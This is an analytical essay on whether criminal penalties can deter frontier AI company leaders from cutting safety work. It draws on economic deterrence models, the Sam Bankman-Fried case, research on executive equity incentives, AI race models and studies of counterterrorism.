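A leader who can go to prison only after a disaster has to estimate both the chance of the disaster and the chance of conviction if it happens. Suppose these are really 5% and 40%, so the chance of prison is 2%. That is just enough to deter an Anthropic co-founder with logarithmic *u* from seeking a 10% rise in a $20 billion stake. Now suppose the co-founder believes the company's safety work has reduced the chance of disaster to 0.5%. They then put their chance of prison at 0.2%, a tenth of what is needed to deter them. Replacing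 the 20-year term with life in prison would lower the break-even probability only to about 1%, still five times the co-founder's estimate.

Competition further weakens the threat. If five companies have equally dangerous models and each leader honestly estimates the danger, some estimates will be too high and others too low. The leader with the lowest estimate is the most likely to release first, even if the five are right on average. A threat that would deter the typical leader can therefore fail to deter that one.

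Optimism about safety matters less if the crime is the unsafe act itself, such as skipping a required test or lying about its result. Leaders know whether they skipped the test, however safe they think the model is, though they can still be wrong about whether anyone will find out.

### Sam Bankman-Fried

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the trading firm Alameda Research, and became a billionaire who said he meant to give most of his money away. He is a useful case because he publicly explained his attitude to risk before he was ruined. In a January 2022 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen (*Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*, Conversations with Tyler, 2022), he said he felt strongly that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about the welfare of society. Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49%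 chance of destroying everything, and asked whether he would keep playing it, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried had some reservations about whether a second Earth would double the value, but he defended playing on. When Cowen suggested that he would end up with nothing, he replied that he might instead end up with "an enormously valuable existence".

After *n* rounds of this game, the chance that anything is left is 0.51*ⁿ*, and if anything is left there are 2*ⁿ* Earths. The expected number of Earths is therefore

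(2 × 0.51)*ⁿ* = 1.02*ⁿ*

which grows by 2% a round. After 10 rounds the average is 1.22 Earths, but the chance that any Earth has survived is about 1 in 840. After 100 rounds the average is more than 7, and the chance of survival is about 6 in a million trillion trillion. The average keeps rising because the prize for surviving grows slightly faster than the chance of surviving shrinks. Somebody who never stops playing is certain to lose everything. If the same odds applied to money, a person with logarithmic utility would bet only 2% of their wealth in each round, and would never go broke.

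A person only has to be risk-neutral to accept the bet Bankman-Fried was defending, because its average outcome is better than not playing. The same person would refuse it if the odds were 49 to 51. In Becker's model, a risk-neutral person responds equally to the certainty and the severity of punishment. Bankman-Fried was also talking about the welfare of the world, and did not say how he would feel about gambling with his own years in prison.

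FTX collapsed in November 2022. Customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion, according to the figures the judge used at sentencing (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). A jury convicted co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy on November 2, 2023, and the judge, Lewis Kaplan, sentenced him to 25 years on March 28, 2024. Prosecutors had asked for 40 to 50 years, the defence had asked for five to six, and the federal sentencing guidelines recommended 110 (Bradley, 2024, *Crypto Comeuppance*). For someone who discounts the future at 10% a year and finds every year in prison equally bad, a 50-year sentence would have been only 9% worse than 25 years.

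Judge Kaplan thought that Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk explained the crime. According to Fortune (2024), Kaplan cited a remark Bankman-Fried had reportedly made to Caroline Ellison, Alameda's former chief executive, that he would accept a coin flip between destroying the world and making it twice as good. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reports that Kaplan described him as weighing the risk of getting caught against the chance of large gains, which is almost exactly how Becker models an offender.

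But Kaplan also said that Bankman-Fried regretted "a very bad bet about the likelihood of getting caught", according to DW's *Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years over FTX fraud*. That sounds more like misjudging the odds than accepting a risk he understood. The defence argued that he acted in good faith while two legitimate businesses failed, but the jury rejected this. Still, if he had half persuaded himself that he was only borrowing the money, he may have put his chance of prison near zero, and the threat of a longer sentence would have done little to deter him.

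The appeals court's decision leaves little room for that sort of self-persuasion as a defence. On June 12, 2026, the Second Circuit upheld the conviction, ruling that the fraud was complete as soon as Bankman-Fried transferred customers' money to Alameda, however strongly he believed he might return it, as ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) reports. The court also upheld an order to forfeit $11 billion. He applied for a presidential pardon the same week, and in September asked the Supreme Court to review both the conviction and the forfeiture, which he called a "crushing fine" in his petition, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*. The petition was still pending on October 23, and the government's response was due on November 16, according to YesPress' *Sam Bankman-Fried and the price of being believed* (2026).

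Bankman-Fried committed fraud when it was already a serious crime, so the threat of a long prison sentence does not deter every founder with billions at stake. We can't infer from his case how many founders the threat does deter, because those founders never end up in court. We also can't infer that his views on risk caused the fraud. Plenty of people may share those views and run honest businesses, but reporters would have no reason to go through their old interviews.

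Bankman-Fried went to prison after FTX had collapsed and he had lost his fortune. If his investments had paid off in time for him to return his customers' money, the customers might never have found out that it was gone. He would have committed the same crime but been much less likely to go to prison, so the threat was weakest in the outcome he was betting on.

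## How do shares and limited liability tilt the bet?

When Sam Bankman-Fried's investments failed, his customers and lenders bore most of the loss, but he would have shared in the profit if the investments had succeeded. He had to commit fraud to get that arrangement, while the owners of an ordinary company can get a similar one legally because shares have an option-like payoff. The payoff grows with the company's success but cannot fall below zero, however badly the company fails.

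### Why a share pays like an option

A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a price set today. If that price is $100 and the share rises to $150, the option is worth $50. If the share falls to $90 or to $1, the holder doesn't use the option, and it is worth nothing. Big swings in the share price therefore help the holder, who gains more from a larger rise but loses nothing extra from a larger fall.

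In *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) explained how debt changes the behaviour of an owner who runs a company. Lenders have the first claim on the company's value, up to the amount they are owed, and shareholders get the rest. In effect, shareholders have an option to buy the company back by repaying the debt, and they can walk away if the company is worth less than the debt. Jensen and Meckling compared this to playing poker with borrowed money when you can lose only a small stake of your own.

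Suppose a company owes $100 million and its owner can choose between three projects. Two of them are gambles, each decided by a coin flip. The figures are illustrative averages in millions of dollars.

| Project | Value of the company | Shareholders get | Lenders get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe: $120 million for certain | 120 | 20 | 100 |
| Fair gamble: $40 million or $200 million | 120 | 50 | 70 |
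| Bad gamble: nothing or $200 million | 100 | 50 | 50 |

The fair gamble creates no extra value, but it moves $30 million from the lenders to the shareholders. The bad gamble makes the company $20 million less valuable than the safe project does, and the shareholders still gain $30 million from it. Write *V* for the value of the whole company, *B* for the value of its debt and *S* for the value of its shares, with 1 for the safe project and 2 for the gamble. Then

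*S*₂ − *S*₁ = (*B*₁ − *B*₂) − (*V*₁ − *V*₂)

For the bad gamble this is 50 − 20 = 30. The shareholders profit whenever the lenders lose more than the company does.

Lenders understand this and protect themselves. As Jensen and Meckling pointed out, nobody will lend $100 million to a company whose owner has put in $10,000. Lenders who expect an owner to gamble also pay less for the debt or write conditions into the loan, so the owner bears the cost of the temptation. But people whom an AI accident might hurt have no contract with the company, so they can't charge it for the risk or attach conditions.

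### Harm that a company cannot pay for

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analysed what happens when the potential victims are strangers. People or companies are judgment-proof if they cannot pay in full for the harm a court holds them liable for.

Let *x* be the cost of taking care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident, which falls as care increases, and *L* the harm an accident would do. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises

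*x* + *p*(*x*) × *L*

A risk-neutral injurer whose assets *A* are smaller than *L* can lose only *A*, so they minimise *x* + *p*(*x*) × *A* instead. This leads them to take too little care, or none if *A* is small enough.

For example, suppose a safety measure costs $2.5 billion and lowers the chance of a $1 trillion accident from 3% to 1%. It prevents $20 billion of harm on average, eight times its cost. But a company with only $100 billion to lose saves just 2% of that, or $2 billion, on average, so it skips the measure.

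This example assumes strict liability, where the company pays for any accident it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it was careless. Taking the measure then removes the entire 3% chance of losing $100 billion, which is worth $3 billion, so the company takes it. Shavell showed that a negligence rule can produce the right level of care even when the injurer could not pay for all the harm, but that it also fails when the injurer has too little to lose. For example, if the measure cost $5 billion, the company would skip it under either rule.

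*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) applies this argument to AI. The richest AI companies might be able to pay for a disaster like Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage, but Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. He proposes making the other frontier companies pay whatever the responsible one cannot, partly to give them a reason to watch each other.

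Shavell considered several other remedies. Compulsory insurance works well if insurers can see how careful their customers are, but it can make things worse if they can't, because an insured company has less to lose from an accident. The last was criminal punishment, especially prison, for people who would be too careless if they could lose only their assets.

### A bet with three outcomes

A hypothetical leader owns 1.4% of a frontier AI company, about the same share as an Anthropic co-founder, and is deciding whether to cut safety work to move faster. If the company wins the race to build the most valuable AI, it will be worth $2 trillion and the leader's stake $28 billion. If it loses or causes a catastrophe, the stake will be worth nothing. These numbers are again only illustrations.

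| Outcome | Chance if careful | Chance if safety is cut | Leader's stake | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company wins | 20% | 25% | $28 billion | None |
| Company loses | 79% | 72% | Nothing | None |
| Catastrophe | 1% | 3% | Nothing | $1 trillion |

Cutting safety raises the average value of the leader's stake by $1.4 billion, from $5.6 billion to $7 billion, and the average harm to others by $20 billion, from $10 billion to $30 billion. The catastrophe costs the leader no more than losing to a competitor would, so only the first row of the table affects their finances. If the catastrophe did $16 trillion of harm instead of $1 trillion, cutting safety would raise the average harm by $320 billion, and the leader would still gain $1.4 billion.

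Together, the shareholders gain $100 billion on average, five times the added harm. If that were all new wealth, cutting safety might be good for society, but in a race much of it would come from rivals. If another company would otherwise have built an equally valuable AI, the extra five percentage points mostly change whose shares are worth $2 trillion, and the public gets a higher risk of catastrophe for very little benefit.

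Even without limited liability, the bet could still favor the leader. If shareholders had to pay for the company's damage in proportion to their shares, the leader would owe $14 billion after a $1 trillion catastrophe. The extra 2% chance of this costs $280 million on average, so the leader would still come out $1.12 billion ahead. After a $16 trillion catastrophe, the leader would owe $224 billion. That bill would be enough to deter a leader who could pay it, but this one would be bankrupt long before paying it all.

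The example may overstate leaders' incentive to cut safety, because a company that loses the race may still be worth a lot. If it were worth $500 billion, the leader would have $7 billion to lose in a catastrophe, and the gain from cutting safety would fall to about $0.9 billion. If it were worth $1.43 trillion, the gain would disappear. Shares therefore give leaders the most reason to cut safety when the winner takes nearly everything, and can make them more careful when the company would do well even if it lost the race.

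### Adding the threat of prison

Now suppose that causing the catastrophe is a harm-triggered offence, meaning a crime that prosecutors can charge only after serious harm has happened. If there is a catastrophe, the leader has a 30% chance of going to prison. The chance of prison is then 1% × 30% = 0.3% if they are careful and 3% × 30% = 0.9% if they cut safety, so cutting safety adds 0.6 percentage points. A risk-neutral leader will be careful only if the disutility of prison *D* is at least

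$1.4 billion / 0.006 = $233 billion

This is more than eight times what the leader's stake would be worth after winning. A leader who would give up all $28 billion to avoid prison would still cut safety, because a 0.6% chance of losing $28 billion costs only $168 million on average.

*D* has to be so large mainly because the safety cut adds only a 2% chance of a catastrophe. Dividing by 2% multiplies the $1.4 billion by 50, while dividing by the 30% chance of conviction multiplies it by only 3.3. So even if conviction were certain after a catastrophe, *D* would still have to be $70 billion. If the safety cut itself were the crime, with the same 30% chance of prison whether or not harm followed, $4.7 billion would be enough.

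If courts never convicted careful leaders, cutting safety would raise the chance of prison by the full 0.9 points, and the required *D* would fall slightly, to $156 billion. Shavell found the same advantage in negligence rules, where being careful removes the threat instead of just making it less likely.

The required $233 billion is hard to interpret because few people have a definite price for 20 years of freedom, but we can state the same result without money. Cutting safety adds five percentage points to the chance of winning and 0.6 percentage points to the chance of prison, so the threat deters the leader only if prison is more than 8.3 times as bad for them as winning is good.

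Suppose a leader has 40 years to live, a possible 20-year sentence and $280 million outside the company. If they value a free year by the logarithm of their wealth, as in the earlier examples, going to prison is only about 0.6 times as bad as winning is good. Deterring them would take an added prison chance of about 8 percentage points, roughly 14 times the 0.6 points that the threat adds. That is impossible when cutting safety makes a catastrophe only 2 points more likely. But if extra money stops mattering to someone with hundreds of millions, as in the model where *u* levels off, prison is about 140 times as bad as winning is good, and the same 0.6 points would easily deter them.

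So prison can still deter a leader who only wants a comfortable life, even if the chance of a catastrophe is small. In this example, it doesn't deter leaders who would value $28 billion much more than $280 million.

### Do executives respond to this kind of pay?

There is no record of AI catastrophes to compare with leaders' shareholdings. Most research on equity pay and misconduct is about accounting instead, because companies that misreport their profits sometimes have to correct them publicly. The studies have reached conflicting results.

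*Is There a Link between Executive Equity Incentives and Accounting Fraud?* (Erickson, Hanlon and Maydew, 2006) compared companies that the Securities and Exchange Commission had accused of fraud with companies it had not, and found no consistent link with executives' equity. By 2010, at least ten studies had tested for a link between equity and accounting irregularities. Eight had found one, but their results differed on which kinds of shares or options were responsible. *Chief Executive Officer Equity Incentives and Accounting Irregularities* (Armstrong, Jagolinzer and Larcker, 2010) then matched 4,559 pairs of yearly records from chief executives in similar circumstances but with different equity incentives. It found that irregularities were, if anything, slightly less common where the chief executive had stronger equity incentives.

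One explanation is that an executive with many shares gains more if misreporting raises the price, but also loses more if the price crashes when someone finds out. *The Relation Between Equity Incentives and Misreporting* (Armstrong, Larcker and colleagues, 2013) separated how much executives gain when the share price rises from how much they gain when it becomes more volatile. Ordinary shares mostly reward a higher price, while options can reward both. Misreporting was more common when executives' holdings rewarded volatility, and the link between misreporting and gains from a higher price disappeared after accounting for this.

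Even this result may not be causal. Duke University's *Risk Taking Incentives and Earnings Management* (Mayberry, Park and Xu, 2020) reproduced it, but it vanished after controlling for companies' growth opportunities and how difficult their managers were to monitor. Fast-growing companies grant more options and also have more reason to exaggerate their profits, so options and exaggerated profits can occur together without one causing the other. The paper also used an accounting change in the mid-2000s that made companies count options as an expense and led many to grant fewer. It again found no effect of risk-taking incentives on earnings management.

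Nienhaus (2021), in *Executive equity incentives and opportunistic manager behavior*, used the same accounting change and did find an effect. At the affected companies, options fell from 47% of the chief executive's pay to 29%. Compared with companies that the change hardly affected, these companies became 14–20% less likely to just meet or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Nienhaus found that executives had been hitting their targets by changing the business itself, for example by selling assets or manipulating sales, and found no sign that they had adjusted the accounts. Options plausibly encourage this sort of shortcut more than outright fraud. Cutting safety work to release a model sooner is also a change to the business, though a far more dangerous one.

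Comparing executives within the same company gives a different picture of fraud. Davidson (2022), in *Who did it matters*, studied 1,805 executives and found that those implicated in reporting fraud had significantly stronger equity incentives than colleagues who were not. Differences in growth between companies can't explain this gap. But people who are more willing to take risks may also choose to hold more equity, so the finding doesn't prove that equity caused the fraud.

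The evidence closest to AI safety comes from product recalls. *Throwing Caution to the Wind* (Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, 2015) found that companies which paid their chief executives more in options were more likely to have recalls afterwards, and had more of them. The study covered companies that the US Food and Drug Administration regulates, so many of the products could hurt people. The link was weaker for chief executives who were founders or had been in the job a long time.

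Founders of frontier AI companies mostly own shares rather than options. Shares lose their value if the company fails, so the evidence about options may overstate how much founders' holdings encourage recklessness. But shares become more like options as a company gets closer to a loss it couldn't survive. None of these studies tests what executives do when their decisions could cause a loss that large.

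### Selling before the harm appears

Shareholders who can sell don't have to wait to see whether a bet succeeds. The investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, which collapsed in 2008, show how much this can matter. James Cayne, who ran Bear Stearns until that January, held shares worth $963 million at their peak and got $61 million for them in the bank's emergency sale. Lehman's chief executive, Richard Fuld, lost $931 million on paper. Some commentators concluded from these losses that pay could not have encouraged the banks to take too much risk.

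*The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) calculates that between 2000 and 2008 the top five executives at Bear Stearns received about $1.4 billion from bonuses and share sales, and the top five at Lehman about $1 billion. Fuld alone made $461 million by selling shares. The two teams' holdings had been worth about $800 million and $600 million at the start of the period, so both came out well ahead, while shareholders who held on lost most of their money. The executives also kept all the bonuses they had earned on profits that were later wiped out.

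Bebchuk and his co-authors were careful not to claim that this caused the collapse. The executives still owned many shares in 2008, so they clearly hadn't foreseen it, and optimism alone could explain the risks they took. But their paper losses don't rule out an incentive to take those risks.

Both banks made executives wait five years before they could sell the shares they received as pay. But the executives had been there long enough that another batch of old shares became free to sell every year, so they still always had a reason to care about the current price.

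Anthropic's leaders reached this position only recently. Before the listing, the company considered letting existing shareholders sell some shares in the offering while making them wait longer than usual to sell the rest, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*. The co-founders sold only a small part of their holdings. On November 20, MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reported that insiders still had billions of shares they could not yet sell. The company's filing lists the dates when more restricted shares may become eligible for resale, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026).

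A leader can make the gain from cutting safety certain by selling their shares. Given the same three outcomes, if investors are risk-neutral and know the odds, the company is worth $400 billion (20% of $2 trillion) when the leader is careful and $500 billion when the leader cuts safety. Investors don't mark the price down for the extra risk of catastrophe, because they too lose no more in a catastrophe than they would if a rival won. A leader who cuts safety and then sells everything gets $7 billion instead of $5.6 billion, and keeps the extra $1.4 billion even if the company later causes a catastrophe, unless a court takes it away.

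For a risk-neutral leader, this changes nothing, since a certain $1.4 billion is worth the same as an average of $1.4 billion. A leader with logarithmic *u* becomes somewhat easier to deter. An added prison chance of about 5 percentage points would be enough, compared with 8 for a leader who has to keep the shares. The seller will be rich whether or not the company wins, so they have a better life to lose by going to prison. But 5 points is still far more than the 0.6 in the example.

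Selling is more dangerous when investors can see that a company is moving fast but can't see what it skipped. Suppose they wrongly think the company now has a 30% chance of winning. The company's value rises to $600 billion, and a leader who sells everything gains $2.8 billion, twice as much as one who holds the shares until the race ends. The seller profits from what investors believe on the day of the sale, and the harm that reveals their mistake may take years to appear.

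After the sale, though, the leader has less to gain from the next reckless decision. Someone who has sold 90% of their shares would gain $140 million on average from another cut like the first one, instead of $1.4 billion, and the required *D* falls from $233 billion to $23 billion. The temptation is therefore strongest shortly before a large sale. Making leaders wait to sell until a model's dangers have had time to appear would help more than banning sales altogether.

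Anthropic's co-founders could eventually give up nearly all of their financial interest and still help run the company. A founder who did that would have little money at stake in the next release, so their decisions about how fast to move would have to rest on other considerations.

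## Can prison deter a leader who wants power or believes in a mission?

Sam Altman runs a frontier company without a direct stake in it, so its share price can't be his main reason for moving fast. According to Dina's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (2026), he said in an interview published in October 2026 that money used to motivate him a lot but that there is no more "stuff" he wants. Asked whether he did the job for power, he said that "would be closer to true", and added that he wanted interesting, impactful work and to leave a mark. Weighing prison only against money leaves out most of what a leader like this hopes to gain.

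### What leaders say they want

Statements like Altman's are weak evidence of motives. A chief executive who may soon sell shares to the public has reasons to sound uninterested in money. Admitting to an interest in power is less flattering, so it is probably more informative. Altman's lack of equity is better evidence than either statement, since even a 1% stake in OpenAI would have been worth billions of dollars. But he now calls not taking equity a mistake, partly because it made people trust him less.

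Several leaders have also said that their technology could be extremely dangerous. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence might be the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and founded OpenAI with Elon Musk ten months later, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a Chinese digest of a POLITICO interview. In 2023 Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (quoted in Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause their most powerful work for six months, and he launched xAI that July.

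One explanation is that they don't really believe the warnings. Another is that they think the technology is coming anyway and want to build it themselves. In September 2026, Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes as slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. But Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic will do most of this only if the whole industry does.

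Altman rejected Anthropic's call for slower development, according to Revell's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks* (2026). In Huxiu's digest, he says society should accept limited harms in return for AI's benefits, but never the risk of a devastating catastrophe. He also says safety rather than business pressure must determine how fast OpenAI moves (Fortune, *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*, 2026).

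OpenAI's behavior fits both caution and competitiveness. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed an internal safety evaluation. But *Sam Altman was ‘0%’ excited to be a CEO* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Altman also expects to declare a "code red", an all-out effort to answer a competitor, once or twice a year as part of "making sure that we win in our space".

### When the outcome matters more than freedom

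A leader who believes their company will cure most diseases, or save humanity from a reckless competitor, may value that more than their own freedom. Let *M* be the number of years in prison they would accept to win the race.

In the previous section's example, cutting safety raised the company's chance of winning by five percentage points and the leader's chance of a 20-year sentence by 0.6 points. The threat works only if

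0.006 × 20 > 0.05 × *M*

so it fails for anyone with an *M* above 2.4 years. A founder wouldn't have to be a fanatic to accept two and a half years in prison for the success of their life's work.

The threat is much stronger if cutting safety is itself a crime. A 30% chance of prison would then deter any leader with an *M* below 120 years. A leader with 40 years left to live and an *M* of 120 would accept certain death for a one-in-three chance of winning. Some people might, but far fewer than would accept two and a half years in prison.

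Prison also takes leaders away from their mission, because nobody can run a frontier AI company from a cell. Suppose a leader values each year in charge as much as three ordinary years of freedom and expects the race to end in five years. The leader loses the equivalent of 15 ordinary years if a five-year sentence starts now, but only five if it starts after the race. A fairly short sentence could therefore frighten this leader, as long as the courts act quickly.

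The threat of prison may deter people who want power or recognition for themselves more than people who only want AI to turn out well. Someone in the second group loses less if a trusted colleague can take over, because their goal can be achieved without them. If one of Anthropic's seven co-founders went to prison, for example, the other six would still be there.

### Punishing people who break the law for a cause

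Nobody has tested how AI founders respond to criminal penalties, but researchers have studied governments' attempts to deter terrorists, who often break the law for a cause.

*The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland* (LaFree, Dugan and Korte, 2009) examined six British measures against Irish republicans between 1969 and 1992. It used a Cox proportional hazard model to estimate how much each measure changed the risk of another attack at any given moment. The risk rose after three of the measures and fell after one.

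According to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, three measures seemed to backfire: the detention of nearly 2,000 suspects, a policy that included treating jailed terrorists as ordinary criminals, and the killing of three members of the Irish Republican Army in Gibraltar. Only one seemed to work, a surge of more than 30,000 troops called Operation Motorman. It may have worked because so many soldiers made attacks harder to carry out, so it may not show that fear of punishment deterred anyone.

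*Moving Beyond Deterrence* (Dugan and Chenoweth, 2012) tested whether the number of repressive or conciliatory actions by the Israeli government in one month predicted Palestinian attacks in the next. Dugan and Chenoweth studied the period from June 1987 to December 2004, using software and research assistants to extract 6,070 government actions from about 243,000 Reuters articles. They rated each action on a seven-point scale from full concessions to deadly force. Their main analysis covered 191 months and controlled for attacks in the previous four months.

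Repression didn't reduce attacks in any of the three periods studied. During the Second Intifada, from 2000 to 2004, each extra repressive action in a month was associated with about 2% more attacks the next month, and each extra conciliatory action with about 5% fewer.

Dugan and Chenoweth explained this using the same formula as Becker. A terrorist attack may benefit a whole movement, while the punishment falls on one person, so even death can be too small a penalty. They concluded that a penalty has to affect more than the individual to deter such an offender. A leader with a high *M* poses a very similar problem.

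Their findings are contested. Alimi and Maney (2022), in *Rethinking Moving beyond Deterrence*, used declassified Israeli security records for 1987 to 1992 because they thought news reports would miss repression the authorities had concealed. They found no support for the claim that conciliation reduces attacks. Governments may also become more repressive when they expect violence, which would make repression look less effective than it is. Hsu and McDowall call the effect of counterterrorism on later attacks an open question.

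Executives should be easier to deter than terrorists. Many of the Israeli actions, such as curfews, affected people who had done nothing wrong, and the resulting anger could bring in recruits. A trial of one executive for falsifying a safety test is unlikely to inspire others to falsify theirs. A founder can also pursue most of their mission legally, by running the test and releasing the model later. Neither study measured the effect of making prison more likely or sentences longer. The evidence gives good reason to doubt that personal penalties work on everyone, but little basis for estimating how many AI leaders would ignore them.

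### If we don't build it, someone worse will

A leader may also cut back on safety because they think a less careful competitor would otherwise win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that whoever is willing to abandon safety may reach superintelligence first. It cites a 2020 count that found 72 research programs on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

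The belief that a rival is worse is convenient for someone who wants to win anyway, but it could also be sincere and even correct. Imagine two companies in a race that one of them will win. They have equal chances if both are careful or both cut safety, and a company that cuts safety alone has a 75% chance. The leader of one thinks its AI would cause a catastrophe with a probability of 5% if it is careful and 8% if it cuts safety. They think the rival's AI would be more dangerous, at 8% and 20%. The table gives this leader's estimate of the total chance of catastrophe. (The numbers are illustrative.)

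| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| Leader is careful | 6.5% | 16.3% |
| Leader cuts safety | 8% | 14% |

Cutting safety seems to make the world safer if the leader expects the rival to cut it too, but being careful is better if the leader expects the rival to be careful. The rival's leader may reason the same way, and then both could cut safety because each distrusts the other.

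This leader isn't thinking about prison, but the law can still change their decision by making the rival more careful. If both companies obey the law, the estimated risk falls from 14% to 6.5% and the leader no longer has a reason to cut safety. But if the rival can ignore the law, perhaps because it is in another country, the leader has a moral reason to break it, since being the only one to obey would raise the estimated risk to 16.3%.

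There is some experimental evidence that people respond to what their rivals do. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a simple race in pairs. In each round, a player could move forward one step safely or 1.5 steps unsafely. Unsafe moves paid more at first, but they increased the player's own risk of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

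Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference. But the odds of a player choosing an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high after an opponent had made one, and players who had fallen behind took more risks than those who were ahead. The players' general attitudes to risk, measured separately, didn't predict their choices.

The players risked money in a game rather than years in prison, and the researchers looked for the effect of opponents' moves only after their planned tests had found nothing. Still, the experiment suggests that a bigger personal penalty may do little to deter a leader who can see a competitor pulling ahead.

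### A penalty that applies to everyone

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race, and the model can be used to compare a penalty on one company with a penalty on all of them. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

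Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when

*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

or when *s* is 1, if the formula gives more than that. With two teams and both *µ* and *e* equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 50%, so the chance of disaster is also 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If there are two teams but enmity is only 0.5, both choose complete safety.

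The original model has no punishment, but one can be added by giving a leader who chooses safety *s* an expected sanction of 0.2 × (1 − *s*). A leader who takes no precautions then expects to lose 0.2, a fifth of the difference between success and disaster. The table gives the results for two teams, A and B, with *µ* and *e* equal to 1.

| Who fears the penalty | A's safety | B's safety | Chance of disaster | Value to A | Value to B |
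|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Only A | 68% | 61% | 36% | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Both | 70% | 70% | 30% | 0.29 | 0.29 |

If only one of two competing leaders fears a penalty, that leader is worse off because they win less often. But if both fear it, both are better off than with no penalty, even after subtracting the expected sanction, because neither has to take as much risk to keep up. A leader could therefore sensibly oppose a criminal law that applies only to their own company but support the same law if it applies to everyone. Amodei's position on pacing the frontier follows the same logic.

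B in the middle row could also represent a leader who faces the same law but cares too much about the mission to fear prison. B still becomes safer, going from 50% to 61%, because A races less hard. So the law can influence a leader who doesn't fear prison by deterring competitors who do, although it works better if everyone fears it.

The model leaves out a lot, including how a race develops over time. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out that the teams choose their safety only once and can't react to each other. This matters for laws that require disclosure. In the two-team example without a penalty, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the teams know each other's capabilities. But in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models companies that adjust their speed as they go, hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace.

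In the models discussed in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), penalizing all unsafe development sometimes slows development that would have been worth the risk. Penalizing only developers who break a voluntary promise to be safe avoids this problem and still reduces unsafe development, but developers would need some reason to make the promise.

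### Winning as a way to escape prosecution

A company that builds a superintelligent AI first might become so powerful that no government would dare to prosecute its leaders. A leader who expects to get there first might therefore ignore the threat of prison. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* that Altman has said he worries about control of AI ending up in too few hands.

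If winning the race would make a leader immune, the threat of prison weakens as the leader becomes more confident of winning. Suppose cutting safety carries a 30% chance of prison for everyone except the winner. A leader with a 25% chance of winning still has a 22.5% chance of prison, which is only a quarter lower. A leader who is 90% sure of winning would estimate the chance of prison at just 3%, so overconfident leaders are the least likely to worry about it.

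The threat of prison could make a leader more reckless. If the sentence is 20 years, someone who has already committed the crime can expect to spend six years in prison on average if they don't win the race. Winning would spare them that, which gives them another reason to speed up. This is a strong argument for bringing charges early, before leaders have a chance to put themselves beyond the law.

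At least for now, governments have considerable power over AI companies. Rogelberg reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two newly released models over national security concerns. A frontier company also needs data centers, electricity and chips, and a government can cut off all three. A more ordinary problem is that political friends could protect a leader from prison long before superintelligence could.

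### When nobody is left to prosecute

If an AI kills everyone, there will be no court and no defendant. Leaders who aren't careful enough to protect their own lives seem unlikely to become careful because of the threat of prison.

This objection is very strong for harm-triggered offences. Suppose again that cutting safety adds two percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, and that half of such catastrophes kill everyone. A leader with 40 years to live loses 0.4 years on average from the extra risk of death. The extra risk of prison takes away only another 0.06 years, assuming a 20-year sentence and a 30% chance of conviction after a catastrophe that people survive. A leader who isn't deterred by losing 0.4 years probably won't be deterred by losing 0.46.

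But if cutting safety is itself a crime, prosecutors don't have to wait for a catastrophe. A leader facing a 30% chance of 20 years in prison loses six years on average, 15 times as much as from the added risk of death, so prison would be the larger threat even though death is worse.

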